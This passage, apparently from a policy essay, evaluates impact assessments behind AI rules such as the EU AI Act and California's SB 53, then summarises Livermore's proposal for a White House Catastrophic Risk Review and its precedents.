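| California's SB 53 (2025) | Written alongside the bill | None compared | No, only the state's own costs | Yes, after objections |
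| California's privacy and automated-decision rules (2025) | Before the final rules | Required by law | Partly | Yes, after objections |

The AI Act is rated only "partly" on alternatives because three of the five options would have imposed the same duties on high-risk systems. The other two, a voluntary label and separate laws for each sector, were real alternatives. But comparing the first three would have been little help to anyone who doubted that the duties were worthwhile.

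California's privacy agency comes closest to showing that an assessment informed a decision, because it published estimates of both costs and benefits and then narrowed the rules. But the businesses and the governor who objected might have got those changes without any figures. An assessment has some influence if it gives critics a number to object to, but that is different from officials changing their minds because of the analysis.

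The timing of assessments is often unclear because governments publish finished documents and rarely say when they started work. For the AI Act, the public record shows only when the Regulatory Scrutiny Board received a draft, and officials could have begun the analysis long before that. The Commission's files might not settle the question either, since the Ombudsman found that the Commission had kept no written reasons for skipping assessments in several other cases. The exemption for export controls also meant that the public could not comment on a draft of the Diffusion rule first.

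The table shows that officials in these cases rarely gave themselves much chance to learn that they were wrong, but a better assessment might not have changed their decisions. The Commission might still have picked a list of high-risk uses, and California might still have dropped the audits from SB 53.

### Rules that nobody proposes

These questions apply only when there is a proposal to examine, and Livermore complains that the White House office has little say over what agencies propose.

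That matters because agencies have reasons not to regulate. New rules take years of work and can fail in court, while an agency that does nothing rarely has to defend itself. Judges can order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but they almost never do. Livermore calls the picture of agencies trying to regulate everything they can a caricature. If it were accurate, agencies would propose every worthwhile rule along with many bad ones, and reviewers would only have to remove the bad ones.

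He gives three reasons why agencies are especially likely to neglect catastrophes. First, often no agency is clearly responsible. When he was writing in 2022, none had taken the lead on advanced AI. Second, most of the possible victims can't vote in the country making the decision, because they live abroad or have not been born. Third, people tend to ignore very small probabilities. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike hardly matters before the next election, but it adds up to about 5% over 50,000 years.

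Livermore accepts that the last reason can also work the other way. People often overestimate dangers that are vivid or dreadful, and films have made some AI disasters easy to imagine. His case is therefore stronger for dull or unfamiliar risks than for those that already get a lot of attention.

He proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, which the president would order and the White House office would run with officials from other agencies. They would ask the public to help identify risks and possible responses. They would then compare the costs and benefits of those responses and recommend the best. They could recommend new laws and research funding as well as rules, which matters for AI because existing agencies may lack the necessary powers. After clearing the backlog of neglected risks, they would repeat the review regularly.

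There are two main precedents. Under George W. Bush, the office sent agencies about a dozen "prompt letters", or public requests to act. Livermore considers perhaps the most successful to be one that urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats. Barack Obama later ordered agencies to look for existing rules that needed changing, and they found several hundred possible reforms with projected net savings of billions of dollars.

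Both examples show that the office can start work as well as check it. But Livermore admits that the results were not overwhelming and that agencies might have used the time better. The precedents were also easier than AI would be, because the health effects of trans fats were measurable and Obama's agencies were reviewing rules that already had a track record. A review of AI catastrophes would have to rely on scenarios, experts and break-even calculations, all of which have weaknesses.

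The office would also need more money and staff, since Livermore describes it as already overstretched. The review would depend on a president who wanted it. Trump could have ended a review created by executive order as easily as he revoked Biden's order on AI. Congress could make the review more durable by requiring it by law.

A review would at least make officials give reasons for inaction. For example, it could have required them to compare the White House's voluntary accord with a binding rule. Outsiders could then have asked when officials chose the accord and whether they had seriously considered the alternatives.
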